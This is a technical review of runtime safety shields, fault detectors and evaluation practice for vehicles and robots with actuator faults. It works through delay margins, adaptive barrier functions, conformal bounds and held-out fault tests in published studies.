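A shield that uses the same command for every fault in a set restricts even a healthy vehicle, and for some vehicles, such as a quadrotor that may lose any one of its rotors, no usable shared command exists. Many designers therefore let the shield estimate the fault in flight. It can then restrict a healthy vehicle less and choose a correction that suits the fault, but the guarantee depends on how quickly and accurately it estimates the fault.

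### The cost of delay

Suppose a vehicle is at rest near a boundary when a fault starts pushing it towards the boundary with acceleration a_f. Nothing opposes the push for the first τ seconds, which include the time to detect the fault, identify the faulty actuator, change the control law and wait for the healthy actuators to respond. The vehicle then decelerates at a_r.

1. During the delay the vehicle covers a distance of a_f τ²/2 and reaches a speed of a_f τ.
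2. Stopping from that speed takes a further (a_f τ)²/(2a_r).
3. The sum is the margin the vehicle needs when the fault begins:

margin = (a_f τ²/2)(1 + a_f/a_r)

With a_f = 4 m/s² and a_r = 2 m/s², a delay τ of 0.5 s requires a margin of 1.5 m and a delay of 1 s requires 6 m, so doubling the delay quadruples the margin. A vehicle already approaching at speed v requires vτ + a_f τ²/2 + (v + a_f τ)²/(2a_r), which is much larger even when v is small.

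| Delay τ | Margin from rest | Margin when approaching at 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 m | 1 m |
| 0.25 s | 0.4 m | 2.9 m |
| 0.5 s | 1.5 m | 5.5 m |
| 1 s | 6 m | 13 m |

Errors in the estimate also reduce the safety margin. If designers assume the damaged vehicle can decelerate at 3 m/s² but its actual limit is 2 m/s², they will allow about 1.17 m for a delay of 0.5 s, and the vehicle will cross the boundary at about 1.2 m/s.

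The safety margin must already exist when the fault begins, so designers have to decide in advance the strongest push, the weakest recovery and the longest delay it must cover. Even a shield that identifies faults in flight therefore has to be designed for a specified set of faults.

Part of the delay comes from the detector, which usually compares measurements with a model's predictions. A low alarm threshold shortens the delay but causes more false alarms. Running the model can also take a lot of computation for a large system, so *Fault detection via output-based barrier functions* (Ballotta, Peruffo and colleagues) uses barrier functions to condense the system's behavior into a single value. After the alarm, an active design either reschedules its control policy or applies a new control architecture made for the fault (Masti, Grande and Peruffo, 2026).

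### Shields proved with unknown parameters

One way to let a shield learn is to prove it safe before deployment with symbols in place of the unknown quantities, and to fill in bounds on those quantities during operation. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, demonstrate this with a train that must stop before a given point. Its acceleration follows the same equation as the actuator faults at the start of this report:

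actual acceleration = θ × commanded acceleration + φ

The gain θ and the offset φ are unknown constants, and θ is positive. The shield uses a lower and an upper bound on θ and an upper bound on φ. If B is the strongest braking command, the train's guaranteed braking is B times the lower bound on θ, minus the upper bound on φ. The shield allows a command only if the train could follow it for a full control cycle in the worst case and still stop in time.

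For a train travelling at 10 m/s with B = 1 m/s², a shield that starts with θ ≥ 0.6 and φ ≤ 0.1 can assume braking of at least 0.5 m/s² and must keep 100 m free. If measurements later establish that θ ≥ 0.9 and φ ≤ 0, it needs only 56 m.

The proof uses a logic for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion. It relies on an invariant, a condition on the state that guarantees safety and that every control cycle preserves. Wherever the invariant holds, at least one command must be allowed, so that the shield always has a fallback (full braking, in this example). Tighter bounds must never make the invariant stricter, so that learning never turns a safe state into an unsafe one.

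The measurements contain random noise, so each inferred bound has some probability of being wrong. The shield keeps the sum of these probabilities within a fixed limit, typically about one in a million, and skips any inference that would exceed it. Averaging n measurements divides the noise by √n. To infer the gain, the software compares the accelerations produced by two different commands, so this method gives no information about θ while a train holds one command steady. Feng and colleagues forbid the software to select measurements by their values or to reuse them in later cycles, because it could then keep only the favorable ones.

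If the equation and the noise model are right, the train stays safe with at least the chosen probability. This guarantee fails if the brake weakens during the journey, because θ is then no longer constant. Suppose the shield has learned that θ ≥ 0.9 and the true value then drops to 0.6. The train needs 83 m to stop but may have only 56 m, in which case it passes the stopping point at 5.8 m/s. The shield's original bounds covered this fault, but the learned bounds do not, and later measurements cannot widen them because the bounds can only tighten.

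A second example by Feng and colleagues suggests a partial remedy. The unknown is the slope of the track, whose effect can change by only a limited amount per metre, and the shield loosens its bound on that effect as the train moves away from its last measurement. Designers could treat a slowly wearing brake the same way, but a burst brake line would exceed any reasonable limit on the rate of change.

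### Barrier functions for shrinking control limits

van Hilten, Li and de Visser (2026), in *Fault Tolerant Control Barrier Functions*, allow the actuator limits to change during operation. The designer describes the expected change with a "failure function", for example

limit at time t = initial limit × aᵗ

With a = 0.9, the actuator loses 10% of its remaining strength every second. The designer also chooses a recovery function, a command that stays within the shrinking limits and, after some time, stops the barrier condition from getting worse. By the theorem, if the condition holds under this command up to that time, the system can stay in the safe set forever.

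Such a fault reduces control authority over time. For example, if a following car's brakes start at 2 m/s² and weaken by a factor of a = 0.9 every second, they can remove at most 2/(−ln 0.9), or about 19 m/s, of speed in total. A car closing on the one ahead at 25 m/s will eventually hit it, however far away it starts. The shield has to prevent such closing speeds before the brakes begin to fail.

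In the paper's main simulation, a vehicle heads straight for a boundary from 20 m away. When the fault begins, its speed starts rising by 2 m/s every second, and its maximum turning rate, initially 0.5 radians per second, is multiplied by a = 0.9 every second. The vehicle stayed on the safe side whether the fault began before or after the shield took control. To turn parallel to the boundary, the vehicle needs a quarter turn (π/2 radians), but after the fault begins it can turn at most 0.5/(−ln a) radians in total. It therefore cannot recover from a head-on approach if a is below about 0.73.

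The shield leaves a safety margin for the fault before it occurs. In simulations without a fault, preparing for a faster rise in speed kept the vehicle further from the boundary, while varying *a* between 0.8 and 0.9 made little difference.

To apply the method, engineers simulate the recovery from many starting states and store the results in a table. The shield then looks up the entry for the current state and actuator limits. A separate estimator has to supply those limits, and the theory does not yet account for measurement noise or errors in the parameters. The table grows quickly with the number of state variables. With ten values per variable, it has a thousand entries for the three variables of the simulated vehicle and a trillion for the twelve of a typical drone model.

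A sudden fault would break the guarantee. With a = 0.9, a limit takes about 15 seconds to fall to a fifth of its initial value. If a broken linkage causes the same loss at once, the vehicle lacks steering that the shield assumes it will have during those 15 seconds. Designers could add a failure function for this case, but they would have to anticipate it.

### Filters around adaptive controllers

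An adaptive controller doesn't need a diagnosis. It adjusts its own gains until the vehicle behaves like a chosen reference model, whatever the strength of the actuators. While it adjusts, however, the vehicle may leave the safe set. Autenrieb, Fisher and Annaswamy (2026), in *Robust Safety Filters for Lipschitz-Bounded Adaptive Closed-Loop Systems with Structured Uncertainties*, add a safety filter for this period. They consider vehicles of the form

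dx/dt = Ax + BΛu

where Λ contains the effectiveness of each actuator. The values in A and Λ are unknown but constant, and every effectiveness is greater than zero.

Like the missile filter in the previous section, this one changes only the reference command r. It can therefore use the known equations of the reference model. Because the real vehicle doesn't yet match this model, the filter tightens the barrier condition by

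c₁‖e‖ + c₂‖x‖ + c₃‖r‖

where e is the gap between vehicle and model, and the constants c₂ and c₃ increase with the largest error the designers expect in the controller's gains. Under these assumptions, a vehicle that starts in the safe set stays there as long as the filter can meet the tightened condition. The first term disappears as the vehicle comes to match the model, but the other two do not, so the filter stays more cautious than one with exact information about the actuators.

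The theorem assumes constant effectiveness, but one can apply it again from the moment of a sudden fault, provided the gain errors remain within the assumed bound. For example, if a controller has a single gain whose ideal value is 1 when the actuator is healthy, the ideal value rises to 2 at 50% effectiveness, so the error jumps to 1. At 20% effectiveness, the ideal value is 5 and the error jumps to 4. A design that allows for errors up to 1.5 covers only the milder fault. A larger allowance would not help if the actuator cannot accept a command five times as large, because the theory does not account for limits on u. The theorem also does not cover dead or stuck actuators, because no gain can restore an actuator that does not respond to commands.

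In simulation, a quadrotor with a fixed mismatch in its dynamics and actuators had to fly around a spherical obstacle. It collided when using either of two ordinary barrier filters. Two earlier adaptive filters kept it safe, but it oscillated more than with the new filter. The mismatch was present from the start, so the simulation did not test a fault that begins mid-flight.

The mathematics behind this test also has gaps. The barrier function measures only distance while the commands are accelerations, the same mismatch as with the car and the wall. It is therefore unclear whether the filter can always meet its condition. The optimisation program printed in the paper has some signs reversed from those in the theorem, so greater uncertainty loosens the restriction on the reference. Anyone implementing the filter should start from the theorem.

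### Recovery shields with learned models

Engineers may have no equation for the vehicle's motion. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) learns the motion from data with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a variance with every prediction. The shield follows the Simplex pattern, but it surrounds each state predicted under the backup controller with an ellipsoid of likely states. It lets the learned controller act only if every ellipsoid lies in the safe set and the last one lies in a region where the backup controller can keep the vehicle indefinitely.

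Each of these checks has a small probability of being wrong, and the guarantee adds up these probabilities. If the probability is 1 in 10,000 per step, a run of 1,000 steps is safe with a probability of at least 90%. This bound holds only if the backup controller and its region are correct, the model's variances reflect its true errors, and a normal distribution describes the predictions well.

In ten simulated tasks, the shield prevented all violations by the end of training, but some occurred early, before the model had enough data. In the hardest task, a hopping robot with 11 state variables, the shield intervened at every step, so the backup controller ran the robot the whole time and kept it upright. This satisfies the safety guarantee but provides little evidence about whether the shield lets a learned controller perform the task.

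An actuator fault undermines the model and the backup controller together. The region in which the backup controller works depends on healthy actuators, so a weaker actuator may shrink it. Meanwhile the model's variance may stay small. For a fixed choice of kernel (the function k that measures how similar two inputs are), the variance at a new input is

k(new, new) − k(new, old)ᵀ [K + σ²I]⁻¹ k(new, old)

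where K holds the similarities among the old inputs and σ² is the noise variance. The formula contains the states and commands at which the data were collected, but not the measured results. A model with plenty of healthy data might predict that a command changes the state by 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.01. If the actuator drops to 40% effectiveness, the real change is 0.2, which is 30 standard deviations away. Adding a few measurements after the fault does not by itself increase the variance, even if they contradict everything before them. The shield needs a separate test that notices the contradiction and discards the old data.

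Other designs build fault tolerance in from the start. For example, *Learning-Based Fault-Tolerant Control With High-Order Control Barrier Functions* combines Gaussian processes with fault-tolerant control and barrier functions to obtain a probabilistic safety condition for faulty systems.

### Conformal prediction and a new fault

Conformal prediction is a method that turns past prediction errors into an error bound without assuming a normal distribution or any other particular shape. The basic procedure, which Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025) describe in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, is short:

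1. Collect n errors from a calibration period and sort them by size.
2. Choose the probability δ with which the bound may fail.
3. Take the error at rank (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up, as the threshold.

With 99 errors and δ = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th smallest error. The proof requires the new error and the old ones to be exchangeable, meaning that all orderings of the 100 errors are equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so with 90% probability it is among the lowest 90 and does not exceed the threshold.

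A new fault breaks the exchangeability between calibration errors and in-flight errors. Suppose the calibration errors are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so a threshold of about 0.9 covers 90% of them. If a fault doubles every error, the errors range from 0 to 2 and only 45% fall below 0.9. In a shield that uses this threshold as its safety margin, the error would then exceed the margin more than half the time, and more calibration data from healthy flights would not change that.

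Adaptive versions adjust the threshold during operation. In a simple version, the threshold rises by η(1 − δ) after every error that exceeds it and falls by ηδ after every error that does not, where η sets the speed of adjustment. Adding up these changes over T steps gives

share of misses = δ + (final threshold − initial threshold)/(ηT)

If the threshold stays within a fixed range, the last term shrinks towards zero and the long-run share of misses approaches δ, even if the data change over time.

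This average doesn't show when the misses happen. In the example, the threshold has to rise from 0.9 to 1.8 after the fault. With η = 0.05, this takes about 18 misses beyond the usual 10%, most of them within the first hundred steps. Over 10,000 steps, these extra misses raise the miss rate by less than 0.2 percentage points, so the average barely changes even though the bound was unreliable just when the vehicle had to react to the fault. A larger η makes the threshold rise faster but also fluctuate more in normal operation.

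Kwon and colleagues build a shield that estimates the vehicle's behavior as well as the error bound. It represents the dynamics as a weighted sum of functions learned in advance, and refits the weights to recent measurements by least squares. It then predicts the results of several candidate actions and discards those that would come too close to danger. Their analysis relates the prediction errors to the average cost rate, the long-run share of unsafe steps. In a system that acts 50 times a second, a rate of 1% would allow an average of one unsafe step every two seconds. That may be acceptable for a robot that occasionally enters a forbidden zone, but not for an aircraft near the ground.

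The problem statement keeps hidden properties such as friction fixed within an episode. If a fault occurred mid-episode, the fit would mix data from before and after it. For example, if half the measurements come from a healthy actuator and half from one at 40% effectiveness, with similar commands in both halves, least squares estimates about 70%. The shield then overestimates the actuator's effectiveness for as long as the old data remain in the fit. The learned functions must also be able to represent the fault.

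Even without a fault, successive errors in one flight tend to resemble each other, so they are not exchangeable. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, adapt a conformal method so that its guarantee covers a whole trajectory. This is a much stronger requirement than a bound for one step. If each of 100 steps had an independent 90% chance of success, all 100 would succeed in fewer than 3 of 100,000 runs.

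They use the method to calibrate an alarm for a camera system. In their simulator, an aircraft taxies using a neural network trained on images from clear mornings. When rain began after 20 seconds, the network's position estimates deteriorated at once, and the aircraft ran off the runway in all 20 simulated runs. Calibrating the alarm takes far less data than retraining the network, but it still requires examples of the new conditions. Engineers can collect these by driving an aircraft in the rain a few times before putting it into service, but they can't collect examples of an actuator fault nobody has anticipated.

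### Keeping a fallback within reach

When an alarm sounds, the vehicle must still be in a state from which its fallback works. A delivery drone that responds to every fault by landing is unsafe if the fault occurs over a busy road. Sinha and colleagues therefore require a fallback to be available throughout normal operation. They define a recovery set as a region in which a simple policy can keep the vehicle safe using only the sensors that still work. A drone on the ground with its motors off is in such a set. During normal flight, the controller accepts only plans from which the vehicle could still reach a recovery set. They study perception faults, but they cite earlier work that takes the same approach to actuator failures. Much of that work assumes perfect fault detection.

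Uzun and Daş (2026), in *Backup Control Barrier Functions with Memory for Online Set Expansion*, build a barrier filter on this principle. The filter allows only states from which the backup controller can reach a safe "backup set" within a fixed prediction time without breaking a limit on the way. The backup command is always a valid solution, so the filter always has a command to issue. A short prediction time would normally keep the vehicle close to the backup set. To avoid this, the filter stores regions along earlier backup trajectories and lets new predictions end in them, because a proven route to the backup set continues from each region. In a simulation, a quadrotor completed its task with a shorter prediction time than the standard method needed.

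The filter's stored routes all assume the same vehicle model and backup controller. If an actuator weakens, the vehicle may no longer be able to follow any of them. Engineers would have to verify the routes for the damaged vehicle beforehand, or discard them after the alarm and start from a region they have verified.

Switching to a new shield poses a similar problem. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) studies a robot that discovers obstacles as it moves. The robot's dynamics stay the same, but its safety rules change, and at each change it must be in a state that the new shield can handle. To ensure this, the shield treats everything the robot has not yet seen as unsafe. A shield for actuator faults would similarly have to assume that a fault could begin at any moment. The paper's shield takes between a fraction of a second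 and a few seconds to adapt, which is fast enough for a slow robot. In the delay example above, an adaptation time of 2 s would require a margin of 24 m.

The delay formula gives a simple rule for keeping a fallback available. A vehicle at distance d from the boundary may approach at speed v only if

vτ + a_f τ²/2 + (v + a_f τ)²/(2a_r) ≤ d

With the same accelerations as before, a vehicle 6 m from the boundary may approach at up to 2.2 m/s if the shield responds within 0.5 s. If the response takes 1 s, the vehicle must not approach at all. The rule must hold for every fault the designers want to cover, but the recovery can differ between faults because the shield chooses it after the diagnosis.

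## What counts as a held-out fault

A proof covers the faults its designers specified. Testers instead choose a fault that nobody used in training and watch what happens. Papers often call such a fault "unseen", but the word can mean a rudder that sticks at 37% of its travel when training used 25%, or damage that the simulator cannot represent. The table orders unseen faults by how far they are from the training faults. It assumes a controller trained on a rudder or an aileron stuck at 0, ±0.25 or ±0.5 of full deflection, one surface at a time.

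| What is new about the fault | Example |
|---|---|
| A value between trained values | Rudder stuck at 0.375 |
| A value beyond the trained range | Rudder stuck at 0.7 |
| A different actuator | Elevator stuck at 0.25 |
| A new pattern over time | Rudder moving erratically between 0.05 and 0.45 |
| A combination of faults | Rudder and aileron both stuck at 0.25 |
| A physical mechanism absent from the simulator | Cracked hinge that lets the rudder twist under load |

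Part of this order comes from *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which covers controllers that learn by trial and error. The survey calls a test inside the trained range interpolation and a test outside it extrapolation. Interpolation along a numerical scale is likely the easiest, extrapolation along one is harder, and extrapolation to a new category is the hardest. Actuators are categories, since no value lies halfway between a rudder and an elevator.

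The survey ranks new combinations of familiar values as easier than extrapolation, but the physical effects of faults can add up. In the earlier two-actuator system, a shield can handle the loss of either actuator, but losing both leaves nothing to oppose the disturbance. The survey's ranking may well be right for a vehicle with many spare actuators.

How much a fault in a new actuator differs from the training faults also depends on how the controller is built. Guo and Gao (2025), in *Generalized Locomotion in Out-of-distribution Conditions with Robust Transformer*, trained a simulated six-legged robot with all joints working or with one of three joint motors dead. They then disabled each of the other nine thigh and calf joints in turn and had the robot walk for 20 seconds, and it never fell. Their network shares weights between legs, so it can use on one leg what it learned on another.

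ROAM, a comparison controller, chooses among behaviors learned separately for each training situation. With ROAM, the robot also stayed up with any of three of the nine joints disabled, all on legs that had a different fault in training. With any of the other six disabled, it fell after 2 to 11 seconds on average. None of the nine joints had failed in training, but for ROAM, six of the faults were much further from the training situations than the other three.

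One test can combine several kinds of novelty. Guo and Gao trained a controller in simulation with only the front right leg limping, then tested it on a real four-legged robot with the motors of one leg weakened and another leg tied with a string that limited its movement. The robot stumbled at first, then walked 2.8 m in 10 seconds, while a comparison controller could not move it. The result is encouraging, but if the robot had failed, the test would not have shown whether the cause was the new leg, the combination of faults or the string.

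Training on a longer list of faults turns more tests into interpolation, but it cannot eliminate the other cases in the table. *FT-WBC* (2026) describes how researchers working on walking robots first covered more joints, severities and types of failure, then turned to methods meant for failures outside the list.

### New to the controller, the monitor or the proof

A fault can be new to one part of a system but not to another. For example, the controller of the two-actuator system might be trained with one actuator stuck at 0, −0.25 or −0.5, and a learned monitor might be trained with one stuck at −0.5 or −1, while the shield's proof covers either actuator sticking at any value from −0.5 upwards.

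| Fault | In the controller's training | In the monitor's training | Covered by the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stuck at −0.25 | Yes | No | Yes |
| One stuck at −0.37 | No | No | Yes |
| One moving between −0.5 and −0.1 | No | No | Yes |
| One stuck at −1 | No | Yes | No |
| Both stuck at −0.3 | No | No | No |

The proof covers the moving actuator too, because the barrier condition holds at every instant. A test with this fault could still show whether the controller finishes its task or whether the rest of the model is accurate. By contrast, no shield can guarantee safety when the actuator is stuck at −1, even if the monitor identifies the fault immediately.

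Some monitors need no examples of faults. Lan, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Runtime Monitoring and Fault Detection for Neural Network-Controlled Systems*, compute upper and lower bounds on the state of a system controlled by a neural network, allowing for disturbances and measurement noise. They use the bounds to detect faults in actuators and outputs, and demonstrate the method on a simulated car with adaptive cruise control. If the bounds are sound, a measurement outside them means the model of the healthy system no longer holds, whatever the cause. Every fault is equally new to such a monitor, so detection depends more on a fault's size than on its novelty. A fault too small to push a measurement out of bounds raises no alarm.

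A learned monitor depends much more on its training examples. *A Machine Learning Framework for Fault Detection, Isolation, and Severity Prediction* (2026) trains a neural network on flight data to estimate the damage to each rotor of an aircraft. The network's test accuracy is about 99% per rotor, but according to the paper, the network still needs to be evaluated on completely unseen conditions, such as 30% breakage.

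### A stuck or fluttering rudder

In *Learning Families of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Control Policies with Hypernetwork-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Marquis and Farhood test new fault values and a new fault pattern over time on a simulated small aircraft following a curved path in gusty wind. During training, the rudder or one of the two ailerons was stuck at 0, ±0.25 or ±0.5 of full deflection, for the whole flight or from a random moment onward. They excluded larger deflections because these can make the path impossible to follow. For example, if an aileron is stuck at its limit, the other may have to counteract it, leaving too little control authority to deal with wind.

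All the controllers received the six numbers that describe the fault. A plain neural network took them as extra inputs. In the "conditioned" networks, a second network used them to adjust the main one. The FiLM method scales and shifts the main network's internal signals, while the LoRA method changes its weights. LoRA's "rank" sets how many independent changes it can make.

Each test set had 1,000 episodes. In the static set, a surface was stuck at one of the trained values or at ±0.125 or ±0.375. In the flutter set, a surface jumped between random positions within 0.2 of a central value, holding each for 0.2 to 1 second. The flutter lasted 1 to 10 seconds, then the surface returned to normal. The table gives the results for the rudder, which was harder to handle than the ailerons. An episode's peak error is the aircraft's greatest distance from its intended position on the path.

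| Controller | Static: average peak | Static: worst | Flutter: average peak | Flutter: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 11.6 m | 36.8 m | 79.4 m | 159.9 m |
| FiLM, best version | 9.6 m | 21.3 m | 18.7 m | 26.7 m |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 9.7 m | 21.6 m | 20.1 m | 29.9 m |

The average peak error under static faults was nearly the same at every deflection, so all three controllers appear to interpolate well. The worst static errors are less informative, because the test set mixes trained and new values and the paper does not report which kind produced them.

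Flutter shows a clear difference between the controllers, but the result involves some extrapolation as well as a new pattern over time. When flutter is centred on ±0.5, the surface can reach ±0.7, which is beyond the trained range. It can also leave that range when the centre is ±0.375. Flutter is also temporary, whereas every fault in training was permanent.

The controllers also received the fluttering surface's current position at every step, which a real aircraft might not be able to provide. This let a conditioned network treat flutter as a quick succession of stuck positions, most of them within the trained range. If the diagnosis arrived half a second late, the rudder would often have moved by then. The plain network had the same information and still did badly, which supports the paper's main claim that the way a network uses fault information matters. The result doesn't show that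 the aircraft could cope without that information.

The success of conditioning also depended on details of the design. Under rudder flutter, LoRA's average peak error was 21.7 m at rank 32 and 20.1 m at rank 64, but a rank-48 variant became unstable and its error exceeded 150 m. Marquis and Farhood attribute this to sensitivity to the architecture and the network's starting weights. A designer therefore could not assume that a network similar to one that handled flutter would do as well.

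The experiment did not include a shield, and flight tests are left for future work. It measured how closely a controller follows a path, which is only an indirect measure of safety. Even the two best networks had maximum errors above 25 m, the deviation at which the training software ended an episode early. An error that large might be harmless over open fields but fatal near a hillside.

### A weak rotor beyond the trained range

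In *MAVEN* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a quadrotor flies quickly through a series of waypoints after one rotor has lost part of its maximum thrust. The controller receives no description of the fault. One network uses recent flight data to summarise the craft's behaviour in a short list of numbers, and a second network uses these numbers to choose commands. Both networks stay fixed during flight, so the system adapts only by updating the summary.

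The paper gives the training range as 0 to 50% loss, but its own controller trained on only 20 cases: losses of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50% on each of the four rotors. None of these cases was a healthy craft. The main baseline trained on losses spread across the whole range from 0 to 50%. The same fault, such as a 25% loss, can therefore be held out for the paper's controller but not for the baseline.

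| Thrust loss in the test | For MAVEN | For the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Just below the trained values | Within the trained range |
| 15% | Between trained values | Within the trained range |
| 30% | Trained value | Within the trained range |
| 45% | Between trained values | Within the trained range |
| 60% | Beyond the trained values | Beyond the trained range |

On 100 random simulated tracks, MAVEN and the baseline both succeeded almost every time at losses of up to 45%. At 60%, MAVEN completed over 70% of the tracks and the baseline completed 31%. A controller trained only on a healthy craft completed 69% at a loss of 30% and none at 60%. The 60% results are a fair comparison of how well the two fault-trained controllers' training generalizes, because both had to extrapolate by 10 percentage points.

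The result of the test at a 60% loss could be expected to carry over to losses of up to about 71%. The quadrotor's four rotors can together lift 3.5 times its weight, so each healthy rotor can lift 0.875 of the weight. Level hover takes 0.25 from each. The weak rotor can still lift 0.35 after a 60% loss and about 0.26 after a 70% loss. Beyond about 71%, it can no longer carry its share, and the craft has to give up control of its heading, as it does with a dead rotor. A test at 80% would therefore require a different way of flying, although it is only 20 points beyond the test at 60%.

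Zhou and colleagues also flew a real quadrotor with one propeller replaced by a smaller one. They tested three smaller propellers, which reduced thrust at hover by about 30, 45 and 70%. The quadrotor completed two flights with each, and the weak propeller was in a different position for each pair of flights. These flights test a new physical mechanism to a small extent, because a smaller propeller can also change the rotor's drag and speed of response. But the fault was present from take-off, so the flights do not show how the quadrotor would react if a rotor weakened mid-turn. Like the rudder experiment, they used no shield.

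### How test faults leak into the design

A fault absent from the training data can still influence the design, which makes the test look harder than it was. The most obvious example is giving the controller an exact description of the fault. Such a test shows at most that the controller makes good use of a perfect diagnosis.

Tuning on the test faults is harder to spot. Designers may train several versions, run each on the test faults and publish the best. Suppose eight versions all have a true success rate of 70%, and the designers test each independently on 100 flights. The best of the eight will score about 76% on average, by luck. *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* (Vieira, Bauler and colleagues, 2025) explains the usual remedy, which is to choose between versions on a separate validation set and use the test set once, at the end. The rudder study compares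 at least eight conditioned versions on its static and flutter faults, and describes no separate faults for choosing among them. Luck alone is unlikely to explain the large gap between these versions and the plain network, but it may have improved the exact figures for the best ones.

Vieira and colleagues study a related leak in monitors for bearings in rotating machines. Researchers often cut recordings from one damaged bearing into pieces and divide the pieces between the training and test sets. The monitor can then learn to recognise that bearing instead of the damage. Earlier studies that tried to keep training and test bearings apart found that accuracy fell from nearly 100% to around 40–60%. Part of that drop might have come from training on fewer bearings, so Vieira and colleagues kept the trained model fixed and changed only the test data. They still found that the leak inflated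 the results. A drone study would have the same problem if it recorded ten flights with one chipped propeller and divided the recordings at random.

Testers who have seen the results can also bias a test by choosing fault severities that suit their method. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids this by setting severity levels without reference to any detector's performance. It also reports that detector scores drift upwards during an episode even when there is no fault. A tester who only compared scores before and after a fault would mistake some of this drift for a response to the fault, so the paper compares faulty and healthy runs at the same point in the episode.

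When a controller is trained and tested in the same simulator, the test can miss the simulator's errors. Marquis and Farhood took most of their aerodynamic model from earlier experiments, but added a term for the pitching that occurs when the ailerons move unequally, as they do when one sticks. If the strength they chose for this term is wrong, the controller learns to handle the wrong effect and scores well in the test for doing so. *A Unified Statistical Framework for Multicopter Propeller Damage Diagnosis* (2026) notes that much recent work on drone fault detection relies on simulation or partly physical test rigs. Most of the data in RFlyMAD, a public drone fault dataset that includes real flights, also comes from simulated vehicles.

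Averages can hide the flights that matter most for safety. If 990 of 1,000 flights stray by 5 m and the other ten by 150 m, the average is about 6.5 m. The effect is milder in the rudder study, where the plain network and the rank-64 network have average path errors of 4.3 m and 3.5 m under static rudder faults, but their worst errors differ by about 15 m. Reporting only typical faults has a similar effect. *Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery* (2026) sets a demanding test by introducing faults only after training and telling the controller nothing about them. It tries several severities of each fault, but its tables show only one moderate severity per family.

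### What a paper must disclose

*CAPABLE* (Khoshnazar, Dehghani Tezerjani and colleagues, 2026) is a good example of how to disclose what was held out. It adds a correcting controller to a robot arm whose main controller turns camera images and written instructions into movements. The correcting controller trained with locks on four of the arm's seven joints and received no label for the fault. The main test locked a fifth joint, and its results played no part in choosing the tasks, the settings or the final version of the controller.

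The researchers chose 28 of 40 tasks using only healthy runs and the trained faults. The 28 included 16 tasks at which the uncorrected arm always failed when the held-out joint locked. Over three training runs, with 300 test episodes for each task and condition, average success with that joint locked rose from 24.8% to 59.3%. On eight tasks, they also held out each of six joints in turn, so the claim does not depend on the choice of one joint. They tested the held-out joint with five other kinds of fault, including added friction and a lock that begins late. Most of the tests ran in one simulator, but they also tried the controller on a real arm with joints locked by software.

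For readers to check a claim about a held-out fault, a paper needs to state:

- the faults used to train and tune the controller, monitor and shield, with the actuators, exact values, start times and durations, and the range that any proof covers;
- how the testers chose the test faults, and which faults they excluded as infeasible;
- what information about the fault the system received, how late and with what errors;
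- which test results the designers had seen when they chose the final version, and how the rejected versions performed;
- whether training and testing shared a simulator, recordings or physical parts;
- the number of runs and the average and worst results for each fault, with trained and new values kept apart.

Evaluating a monitor requires further measurements. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026), which studies failure warnings for a robot controller, recommends setting alarm thresholds on separate fault-free data. It also recommends reporting the number of false alarms, the number of missed failures, and the usable lead time, which is the time between an alarm and the failure.

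## Simulation tests of monitors and shields

The rudder and rotor experiments in the previous section tested controllers that flew without a shield. Tests with a monitor or shield can also measure other things, such as how quickly the monitor raises an alarm, how often it raises false alarms, and whether the shield's action makes the vehicle safer. The simulations below differ in how much of this they report, and only some involve actuator faults.

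### A learned fault detector on a quadrotor

Garg and colleagues tested their learned fault detector and its set of barrier functions on a simulated Crazyflie, a small research quadrotor. One motor stopped completely at an unknown time. A neural network takes in the last 100 samples of the craft's position, rotation rates and commanded thrusts. It outputs one number per motor, close to 1 for a working motor and close to 0 for a dead one. If the lowest number drops below 0.1, the software switches from the barrier function for the healthy craft to one for that motor's failure.

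Garg and colleagues compared this network with versions that received the difference between the measured motion and a model's prediction. The test used 1,000 simulated flights, 200 with each of the four motors dead and 200 with no fault. They scored each detector by its lowest accuracy across the four motors, so that poor accuracy on one motor would not be averaged out.

With an exact model, the model-free network did about as well as the others. The researchers then changed the craft's inertia and other parameters by more than 40%. The model-free network's accuracy barely changed, but the model-based detectors became significantly less accurate. This makes sense, because a wrong model produces a gap between prediction and measurement even when all the motors work. The paper plots accuracy against the number of samples since the fault, but its text gives no figures for accuracy, typical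 delay or false alarm rate. A designer would need the delay to work out how much room the vehicle must keep.

The network trained on total failures of single motors, and the test used the same failures from new starting states. The test also used new parameter changes, and one of the two controllers flying the craft was new. The complete system, with detector, switch and barrier functions, appears in one simulated flight, in which motor 2 fails after one second and the quadrotor stays at a safe altitude.

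The soundness theorem does not cover a system that relies on a detector. If the network identifies the wrong motor, the filter will compute commands that depend on thrust from a dead one. The switching rule also does not use the detector's output until it has 100 samples, so if a motor fails before then, the filter keeps using the barrier function for the healthy system.

Training also doesn't guarantee that the learned barrier functions meet the theorem's requirement that the barrier inequality hold at every state. It checks the inequality only at randomly chosen states and keeps at most a million of them. The quadrotor has 12 state variables, so a million points is only as many as in a grid with about three values per variable. Training also stops once the average error is small enough, so some violations can remain.

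Some of the states labeled safe in training may be impossible to recover from. The safe region includes a craft at an altitude of 2 m descending at 8 m/s, while anything below 0.2 m is unsafe. Stopping within 1.8 m takes a deceleration of almost 18 m/s², which requires a thrust of about 2.8 times the craft's weight. If one motor is dead and the opposite one has to idle for balance, the other two must supply all of that thrust. A healthy quadrotor with motors that strong could lift 5.6 times its weight, but the one in *MAVEN* can lift only 3.5 times its weight. It is therefore doubtful that a valid barrier function exists for the whole region.

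The tests also leave out partial and stuck faults. The training labels are only 0 and 1, and the results don't show what the network would output for a motor at half strength. Garg and colleagues leave arbitrary motor thrust and simultaneous failures to future work.

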